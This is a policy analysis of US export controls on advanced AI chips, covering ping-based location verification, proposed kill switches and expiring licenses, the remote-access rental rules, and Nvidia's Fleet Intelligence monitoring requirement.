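The method relies on a feature that advanced AI chips already have. Each chip holds its own secret key, a long number that should never leave it. The chip can sign a message with this key, and a server with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed. A check takes four steps:

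1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and confirms the signature.
4. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare a reply in advance.

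Suppose a chip that should be in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds:

(0.005 seconds ÷ 2) × 300,000 km per second = 750 km

The nearest part of mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so this chip cannot be on the mainland.

The measurement shows only that the chip is somewhere within 750 km of Singapore, an area that includes all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. Real signals are also slower than light in a vacuum. They cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, as the LessWrong post *AI Compute Governance* notes, and indirect cables, busy networks and the chip's own processing add further delay. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, might take 8 milliseconds to answer. The calculation would then give a radius of 1,200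 km, which still excludes mainland China.

A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is inside. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes southern China. It might be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line. Using more servers narrows the possible locations because the chip must be within range of all of them, and one quick reply from a nearby server can be enough to rule out China.

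### Trading certainty for precision

An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how to get a tighter estimate. The servers first ping each other. Because their positions are known, these pings show how far a signal usually travels in a given time on the real network. The servers then send the chip about 20 pings and keep the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay.

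The resulting estimate is more precise but less certain. The note recommends a curve that about 95% of the servers' own measurements fit, so about one in 20 falls outside it even when everyone is honest. No signal can break the limit set by the speed of light, and Singapore is far enough from China that Commerce could use that limit alone there.

Near a border, ping times could not show which country a chip is in. Taiwan is about 130 km from mainland China at the closest point, and light covers that distance and back in less than 0.9 milliseconds. Delays inside the data center could easily be that long. The note recommends extra servers near borders, but for a data center on Taiwan's west coast, an inspection would probably be more convincing than any number of pings.

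### What the tests have shown

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 with a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) call "rudimentary" in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They give no figure for its accuracy. The prototype is good evidence that a chip already on the market can answer a timed challenge, but it provides little evidence of how precisely the answer would locate the chip.

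Nvidia later developed its own version, which times communication with Nvidia's servers and is now part of its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool. A company official described its accuracy as on par with other internet-based services, without giving a measurement, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a reposted Reuters report.

The published accuracy figures come from experiments on ordinary networked computers. One study cited in the design note got a median error of less than 100 km using 80 servers in Europe, and another got similar results with 450 servers in the United States. In *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund promises accuracy within about 50 miles (80 km). That looks optimistic as a general rule, since half the estimates are at least as far off as the median.

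Neither study covered Southeast Asia, where many of the suspected smuggling routes run. Location checks may work less well there because, according to the note, some internet providers send domestic traffic through other countries. A trial in Malaysia and Indonesia would be more useful than another in Europe. An error of several hundred kilometers would not matter much in Kuala Lumpur, so the trial would mainly show how often a data center at its declared location fails to respond quickly enough.

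The system would be cheap. Drawing on the 2024 analysis, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same analysis but gives a total of only less than $1 million over several years.

### Satellites, inspections and company statements

A phone finds its position from satellite signals, but those signals are too weak to reach most server rooms. A data center could put an antenna on the roof, and Europe's Galileo satellites now digitally sign their signals, which makes the signals harder to fake. The design note suggests this as an additional check near borders. The antenna would show only its own position, so someone would still have to establish that the chips were in the building below.

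An internet address is even weaker evidence of where a chip is. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States bars from China, at internet addresses registered there. Lava cautioned that this "is not definitive," because traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). A timed check is better because it relies on how long the reply took rather than the address it came from.

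| Method | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | A running chip is within some distance of a server | Chips in boxes or off the network cannot answer |
| Satellite signal | An antenna's position, often to within meters | The antenna is separate from the chip |
| On-site inspection | A particular chip was in the room that day | Cost, and the need for local cooperation |
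| Live video | Equipment appears to be in the room | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Company statement | The company claims to have all its chips | Depends on the company's honesty and records |

According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested whether such methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. This is plausible because requesting another timed reply costs almost nothing compared with flying an inspector abroad. But the result depends on assumptions about how smugglers would respond, and no one has yet observed their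 response.

As an alternative, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could pick a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy. An owner whose chip is in Shenzhen would probably miss the deadline. They rate this method as highly effective, but the CSET team thinks mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The burden on data centers would be small because they already replace chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45% a year needed replacing. Embassies would need secure storage and staff with some training in spotting fakes, which is harder to arrange than a server that sends pings.

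### Where a timed check is weak

*The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper co-written by GeoComply, which sells location checks, argues that the laws of physics prevent anyone from faking a shorter distance between a chip and the server. No signal can travel faster than light, but the claim also assumes that the reply came from the chip and that the server can be trusted.

The secret key is therefore the most important thing to protect. If someone extracted it, a valid signature would no longer prove where the chip was. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a real risk when an adversary physically has the chip. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their method recognized up to 100% of the chips in small tests, but to be reliable it would have to work across hundreds of thousands of chips and keep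 working as they aged.

The servers also need protection, because an adversary who controlled one could falsify its measurements. GeoComply proposes that the servers regularly check each other's positions, and the design note proposes combining their results so that a few bad results could not change the answer.

None of this helps locate a chip that is still in its box. In 2025 two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments of chips on their way to data centers, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. This works for selected shipments, but not for every server sold abroad.

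A timed check can be useful even if it can be beaten. At present, a smuggler can ship a server to China and hope that nobody visits the original site. With regular checks, the smuggler would have to defeat the system for every server, month after month, or the chips would stop responding and draw attention to the site.

### How a chip could be made to stop working

A kill switch, in the strict sense, lets someone turn off a chip with a remote command. Most of the detailed proposals instead make the chip enforce a limit by itself.

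Expiring licenses are the best developed of these ideas. In January 2024 RAND, a research organization, proposed what it called offline licensing, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the proposal. The manufacturer would sign a license for a certain amount of processing. The chip would check the signature, count its calculations and stop or slow down once it reached the limit. The owner would need a new license to continue, which could arrive as a file, so the chip would not have to be on the internet.

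An H200 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed would use this much in 30 days:

989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^21 operations

A license for that amount would last about a month in a busy data center. A company would need about 10,000 such licenses to reach the Sanders superintelligence bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. A smuggler with 1,000 chips, each with one unused license, could do a tenth of that many operations.

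Geofencing restricts a chip according to its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that would work out its own location and restrict itself in countries under export controls. If it relied on timed replies, slow networks and nearby borders would cause the same problems, and a mistake would also stop someone's work.

Other proposals would limit what the chip can do. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling chips in fixed sets, or restricting how fast they exchange data with chips outside the set. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results. Eight H200s locked to each other could answer users' questions, but they would need about a century to perform 10^25 operations. If links between sets were slowed rather than blocked, a determined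 company might get there sooner. Fixed sets would mostly suit small buyers, because a cloud company could not use them to build a large cluster for honest customers.

Designing a chip to run some kinds of work and block others would be even harder. Training and inference use the same arithmetic, so the chip could not distinguish them by the arithmetic alone. It would have to monitor wider patterns in the work, and customers would reasonably ask who else could see those patterns.

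### The case for disabling chips

A location check produces a lead that someone must then act on, and BIS cannot send agents to seize servers in Shenzhen. If the chips had needed a monthly license to keep running, any servers that reached China in the Earthmade case would have stopped within weeks of the last renewal, long before the arrest.

The effect on prices might matter even more. In October, a seller in mainland China could ask $900,000 for a server with eight H200s because buyers expected years of use. Few people would pay close to that for a server that might stop working next month, so smuggling would become unprofitable without BIS having to find each smuggler.

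Licenses would also give Washington the leverage that David Sacks hopes to get from selling chips to China, because refusing to renew a license would stop chips that companies had already installed from working. Beijing would understand this, so it is unlikely to let its companies depend on such chips.

In principle, a chip that reliably enforced its own license would make tracking unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this point about a proposed secure processor, built into each chip, that would apply rules even when the owner wanted to break them. But the owner of a smuggled chip has physical access to it and as much time as needed to tamper with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, whereas location hardware that strongly resists tampering still needs research.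 A license would have to resist the same tampering, so engineers could not yet rely on it in place of the more limited location checks they could deploy soon.

### Would the checks create new weaknesses?

To answer a challenge, a chip needs code that handles outside messages, and any code can have flaws. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, objects to putting this code in the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that guards keys and customers' data. It argues that a new network path into this area would defeat the area's purpose and make computing on advanced chips less secure in general.

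That goes too far, because cloud companies already use this part of the chip to prove to distant customers that the hardware is genuine, and a location check needs the same kind of signature. In the design note, the server's ordinary processor handles the connection, and the AI chip only signs. Still, R Street has a point about adding code to the most sensitive part of a chip. CSET considered putting the signing function in ordinary software, the cheapest but least secure option, or in new hardware, which would be safest but would not cover chips already in use. It chose firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, as a compromise. Nvidia would have to write that firmware carefully and let outsiders attack it before release.

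In October, Lava found that operators had left a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet. The tool revealed the models and identifiers of more than 12,000 chips at nearly 300 organizations. A flaw in it also let outsiders crash the monitoring, but did not interrupt customers' calculations. No law had required the monitoring. The case supports the worry that a tracking system could leak data.

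Opponents often compare the bill to the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while letting the government listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that Clipper let the government read private messages, while a timed check reveals only a chip's approximate region. This is a good defense of location checks but not of a kill switch. Like Clipper, a kill switch would give an outsider special power over the customer's equipment, and attackers would have a reason to steal that power.

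The bill does not require kill switches, but the Action Fund overstates its case when it claims that the bill prohibits them. On the other side, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law based much of its warning on the original Senate bill's study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. The House drafters have since dropped that study from their version.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, fears that a tracking system would also reveal sensitive sites. A timed check that places a chip within 750 km of Singapore reveals very little, but the bill's optional record of exported chips would list each one's location and user, making it a much better target for a spy. Commerce would need to guard that record even if it never pinged a chip.

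### False alarms and outages

Tracking and disabling differ most in what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose a system checks 100,000 chips a day and one in 1,000 correctly located chips fails because of a network problem, causing 100 false alarms a day. If BIS looked only at chips that failed three days in a row, and the failures were independent, it would expect a false alarm about once in 27 years. The failures would not be independent, since a broken cable can cut off a whole data center for a week, but an official could then telephone the data center and learn about the cable.

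If a geofenced chip shut down after failing location checks, without contacting anyone first, a hospital or bank in Kuala Lumpur could lose its computers because of a fault in an undersea cable. The unsigned design note favors slowing or deactivating chips that fail, but only after the system's accuracy and security have been thoroughly tested.

Licenses could prevent some of these accidents, because a chip with three weeks left on its license would keep working through a week without a connection. But a longer license also lets a smuggler use the chip for longer. A one-year license would be quite safe for hospitals but nearly useless against smuggling. The proposal works only if some license period is long enough to protect honest owners during outages and short enough to hinder smuggling. A month might work, but nobody has tried it in working data centers.

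An attack on a remote shutdown system could also do more damage than one on location verification. If hackers knocked out the servers that send pings, BIS would be unable to locate the chips until the servers recovered, but the chips would keep running. If hackers blocked license renewals for long enough, or stole the means to issue shutdown commands, they could stop data centers in many countries at once. For this reason alone, Congress was wise to separate the two, and Foster's planned bill will need a much stronger security case than the present one.

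### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

Around the end of July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown capabilities in Nvidia's chips. Readers of Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) discussed this claim. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors or kill switches.

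The accusation was easy to make because American politicians had discussed both tracking and disabling chips that May. No law required either feature, and the bill had not yet reached a committee vote. The discussion alone was enough to prompt an inquiry, and Nvidia was still under suspicion when Trump approved H200 sales that December, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis.

Beijing's security concerns may have been sincere. Similar concerns about a rival government are part of why Washington has kept Huawei's equipment out of American telephone networks. But the inquiry also suited the Chinese government because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. It kept limiting purchases of the H200 in 2026, when there was still no tracking requirement, so dropping location checks would probably not have changed that policy.

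American companies could lose buyers in places like Malaysia and the Gulf, where the checks are meant to be used. Governments there may not want Washington to be able to shut down their data centers, and Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, asks whether the rest of the world can accept that risk. If chips ran on expiring licenses, a trade dispute could threaten computers a country had already paid for, and a US promise never to disable them would be hard to believe. Customers would have the same reason to look for other suppliers as they had under the satellite controls, and it would be stronger.

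A location check gives buyers much less reason to worry than a remote shutdown feature would, because it does not let the US government turn chips off. A buyer's engineers could confirm this if Nvidia published the code. Buyers might still worry that a later update would add a shutdown feature, but Nvidia already sends its customers updates, so a government able to force it to add such a feature could do so without a location check.

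## The Remote Access Security Act and the rule on overseas data centers

A location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train a model on them over the internet, and such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licenses for them. The Senate has not passed it, but in November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting the largest rentals.

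### Why a law about goods misses a rental

ECRA applies to "items," meaning goods, software and technology. A company that rents chips receives none of these, only the results of its calculations. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

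In October 2023 BIS began to require a license for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider that operates outside China and would receive the chips itself. The rule did not expressly cover a Chinese customer that only rented chips from someone else.

Demand then moved to China's neighbors. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

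According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS issued a milder warning in May 2025: supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons use. Suppliers must investigate a red flag, but an ordinary commercial rental could still go ahead.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

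The House passed the bill 369–22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsor is Michael Lawler, a New York Republican.

The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA controls. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* summarizes the definition as a foreign person using a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. Commerce could add other forms of access by regulation. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS could require licenses for remote access and penalize violations, but only where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

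This power is broad because it covers software and technology as well as chips, and a "foreign person" need not be Chinese. The main limit is the finding of serious risk, which Commerce would make itself. But the bill does not require Commerce to restrict anything, so nothing would change for Chinese companies until BIS wrote a rule.

In June, Lawler offered the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill. The amendment defines remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis." These words usually describe the fault of someone accused of breaking a law, but here they describe the foreign customer's access. The definition leaves unclear whether a cloud company's own negligence would count if it rented chips to the wrong customer.

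Supporters argue that the rules should be consistent. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says foreign adversaries should not be able to access remotely the chips they are barred from acquiring physically. But Eastland reports that congressional leaders have cleared three bills for the final defense package, and this one is not among them, so it may expire with this Congress in January.

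### When the November rule requires a license

BIS released its rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The bureau will accept comments until January 19, 2027. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the new rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and at their direction. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

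An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a restricted company. The data center can be in any country, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For the H200, the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

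That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Renting about 335 of the stronger B200s would also cross the threshold. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, such as sites that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. A data center must get permission from BIS before it starts providing this much computing power to a restricted company. One that was already doing so has 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

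A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also counts companies that people or companies from those countries own or control. The difference would matter to a Singapore start-up with Chinese owners but no Chinese parent company. The narrower description is probably right, because the other law firms' accounts mention ownership mainly as something data centers must check.

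The data center needs a license even if the chips are rented through an intermediary, such as a Japanese company training a model for a Chinese one. But the rule exempts systems used only to recommend products, services or content, subject to reporting, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips to choose which videos TikTok users see, but not to run a model that makes videos.

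A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients headquartered in the United States or with an American ultimate parent company are exempt if they file reports, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says are due monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

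### A contract for 2,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian data center company agrees to rent 2,000 H200s for a year to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The chips have a combined TPP of about 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. The customer's Singapore address makes no difference, because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

If the chips have not shipped, the exporter needs a license because of the customer, and would need one anyway because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the chips are already in the data center, its operator needs a license before the service begins. The developer could avoid the operator's license requirement by renting only 750 chips, which total 11.9 million TPP.

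The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the developer's access directly, whether the developer rented 2,000 chips or 20. BIS could also regulate access to chips in the United States. The November rule does not appear to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in a Virginia data center, because those chips are not exported.

The AI OVERWATCH Act deals mainly with sales to companies from countries of concern. The Malaysian company is not from such a country, so neither the Senate bill of April nor the July version would require a license for this contract. The July version's certification on remote access applies only when BIS licenses a sale. It would matter if Alibaba bought H200s for a data center in China and a military laboratory wanted to rent them. The White House has since added clauses, still unpublished on December 4, that could cover more rentals.

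| Rental | November rule | Remote Access Security Act | AI OVERWATCH Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H200s in Malaysia, Chinese developer | License needed | BIS could require a license | No license for the rental |
| 750 H200s already in Malaysia, same developer | No license | BIS could require a license | No license for the rental |
| 2,000 H200s in Virginia, same developer | Apparently no license | BIS could require a license | No license for the rental |
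| Alibaba's licensed H200s in China, military laboratory | Adds little to the January rule's ban on such users | BIS could require a license | Commerce must certify against it before the sale |

### Does BIS already have the power?

BIS can reasonably argue that ECRA authorizes the rule on overseas data centers. A shipment to Malaysia is an ordinary export, and BIS has long made licenses depend on how the buyer will use the goods. ECRA also defines a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS can argue that a data center makes such a transfer when it takes on a large Chinese customer. The argument is weakest for contracts signed before the rule, because neither the chips nor their use has changed since.

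According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under ECRA. The firm notes that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the bureau thought it needed a new law.

BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, according to the National Law Review. If so, many data centers have been breaking the law for three years. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's own advice that its rules didn't cover computing services, or with its decision to give companies 90 days to get a license for rentals it says were already prohibited.

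A company would struggle to challenge the rule directly, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual court review. But a company that BIS fined could argue in its defense that the law does not cover services. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of that defense for future rentals, which is a good reason to pass it even though the rule is already in force.

### The customer can lose access but keep the model

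Renting has a security advantage over selling. If relations with China worsened, a Malaysian data center could end its contract with a Chinese developer the same day, but nobody could recover an H200 already sold to a company in Shenzhen. BIS will review rental applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), whereas a Chinese company that wants to own H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. BIS could in principle let a Chinese company rent Blackwells that it would not let the company buy.

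But a developer needs the chips only until it has finished training. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 2,000 H200s would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders superintelligence bill, in:

10^25 ÷ (2,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 × 10^7 seconds, or about 146 days

The developer could then download the model and run it on chips in China, so if the data center ended the contract in the sixth month, it would be too late. Losing access hurts a company that rents chips for inference much more, because it can no longer answer its users' questions. Rentals therefore give Washington some leverage over Chinese AI services abroad, but little over models that are already trained.

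The threshold slows training without preventing it. A developer with 757 H200s, just under the limit, could perform 10^25 operations in about 386 days. It could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers. Those extra chips would not help much with a single large training run, because the chips in such a run must constantly share results, but they would work well for inference and many small experiments.

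The restrictions could also encourage smuggling. The National Law Review suggests that companies had less reason to pay smugglers for advanced chips while they could rent them legally. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so there is no good evidence yet of how much demand will move to the black market.

### Finding out who the customer is

Exporters rarely deal with the people who will rent the chips. Under the rule, they must ask the data center about its customers, including whether restricted companies or people own or control them, and keep records of its checks. Knowledge of a prohibited use includes being aware that one is highly probable, according to Jones Day. If the data center refuses to provide the information, Katten says, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

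This makes it riskier for an exporter to avoid asking questions, but the exporter still depends on the data center operator's answers. The operator may know only the company that signed the contract. Investigators have spent years trying to find out who owns Megaspeed, and a data center operator has fewer ways to investigate a customer's ownership.

The high threshold makes checking customers easier. At about $30,000 each, 758 H200s are worth nearly $23 million, and a data center should be able to investigate a customer that rents that many. But a Chinese developer could set up five companies that each rent 200 chips and do not mention their common owner. The data center would have to check smaller customers too, and compare their owners, to notice that they were renting 1,000 chips in total.

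It is also hard to verify what customers do with the chips. A company could claim the exemption for recommendation systems and also train a language model on the same chips. Monitoring would help, but customers with confidential data would object to the data center inspecting their work.

In November, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If this is measured in chips, an operator with 10,000 H200s could meet Nvidia's requirement and still rent 4,900 to one Chinese developer, more than six times what the BIS rule allows without a license.

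### The burden on cloud companies, and the Chinese alternative

The rule is 132 pages long, and much of it applies to companies outside the United States. Exporters must warn data centers that a later change of customers could require a license. Katten advises that companies financing data centers also review the customer lists. A large cloud company already has lawyers for this work, but a small operator in Thailand may find it cheaper to refuse all Chinese customers, even those renting too few chips to need a license.

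BIS has few ways to make foreign data centers comply. It can cut them off from future American chips, add them to the Entity List and, according to the rule, consider import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should work on operators that plan to expand. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures could provide an independent check.

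Customers might instead turn to Chinese cloud companies. A Malaysian bank has little reason to switch, because the rule does not limit how much it can rent, though it may have to reveal its owners. Chinese developers have a much stronger reason, but there are not enough Huawei chips to replace the Nvidia chips they rent. Data centers outside China also take a risk if they install Huawei's chips, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using them could violate US export rules.

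Chinese cloud companies may already have some Nvidia chips abroad. It is unclear whether Chinese companies acquired Blackwells through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, according to Quartz (2026). In May 2026 BIS allowed data centers to keep using chips they had received without the required license, until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). The November rule still restricts large rentals of these chips to Chinese developers. But BIS enforces it partly by threatening to withhold future chips, which is a weak threat against a Chinese-owned data center that already has little chance of getting a license for more.

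## What chip companies and AI developers have offered, supported and opposed

Nvidia can stop supplying a customer much faster than Congress can pass a law, and it knows its chips better than any official does. On November 30, 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced House investigators, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports what chips they have and where. A year earlier, Nvidia was fighting the GAIN AI Act and the software was optional.

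### How Nvidia's position changed

In August 2025 Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," because hackers could exploit such features (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). That December, Nvidia presented its monitoring software as "opt-in." Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that the software was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

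Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, arguing that the Commerce Department should handle export control: "One source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty." In July, Nvidia warned that limits on remote access could have "a material impact on our business," according to The Standard. By late September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House and Commerce officials to help remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill, according to a Politico report relayed in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

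Two months later, Nvidia expressed "confidence in Congress" to decide with the administration which chips countries of concern may buy, and how many, without committing to any particular limit. It also backed legislation to give the new remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. Nvidia had less to lose from these positions than it would have had a year earlier, because the remote-access rule was already in force and the company had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

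### What the software reports, and to whom

The data center operator installs a small program on each server, which sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data collected, including each chip's model and serial number, the server's public internet address and last start time, temperatures, memory use and errors. The program, whose code is public, cannot change a chip's settings or turn the chip off.

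It is less clear how the service establishes location. The operator supplies the name of the "compute zone," or site, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide. The service also has its own location fields, which may be based on the timing method described in The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). But Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during an audit, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes. A site name typed in by the operator would be much weaker evidence of location than the timing method.

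Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin can sign a record of their configuration, which Nvidia checks daily to confirm that the chip is genuine and nobody has tampered with it. The software also monitors the older H100 and H200 but does not offer this check for them. A smuggler could therefore send H100s to China and program an ordinary computer to keep submitting invented readings under their serial numbers. The scheme is better suited to new sales than to finding older chips, such as the H100s that Earthmade ordered in 2024.

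Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their chips in a BIS audit, so BIS apparently has to ask for the information. According to an early version of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers can choose how long the service keeps their data, and the default is 365 days. If that is still possible, an operator that wanted to hide something could choose a short period and leave an auditor little history to check.

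### Who must use it, and what happens if they refuse

The requirement applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) based outside the United States. It would probably have covered Megaspeed. But it leaves out users such as a Malaysian university that runs its own chips, or a front company that claims to be buying chips for its own use.

Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported, and a small fraction of the 4.3 million Hopper chips that CNAS estimated Nvidia had sold. The number of GPUs covered should grow, since most customers using the software presumably enrolled before the new requirement.

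Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). One possible penalty is the loss of preferred access to chips. Under an earlier rule for Southeast Asia, cloud companies had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings such access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Losing that access would hurt a company that wants to keep expanding, but not a front company that already has all the chips it plans to divert.

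Nvidia also promises to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, but such inspections can miss chips. Before he testified, Huang said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. However, Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some boxes. The count would have missed any chips in them, so it could not show that none had gone to China.

### Nvidia's scheme and the legal duty

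The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act differs from Nvidia's scheme in several ways.

| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's only; generations not announced | Controlled data-center chips from any company |
| Customers | Neoclouds based outside the US | Anyone abroad, with easier checks possible for trusted companies |
| Chips already abroad | Possible, but Nvidia has not said | Only if they change hands or cross another border |
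| Who sets the standard | Nvidia | Commerce |
| Telling BIS about missing chips | No duty announced | Commerce may require it |
| Penalty for refusal | None announced | Fines or prosecution under ECRA |
| Start | No date announced | Final rule due a year after enactment |
| Who can end it | Nvidia, at any time | Congress, or Commerce through a waiver |

Nvidia's scheme could cover chips already installed in Southeast Asia, which the bill mostly leaves out. Nvidia could require customers to enroll these chips before it accepts their next order.

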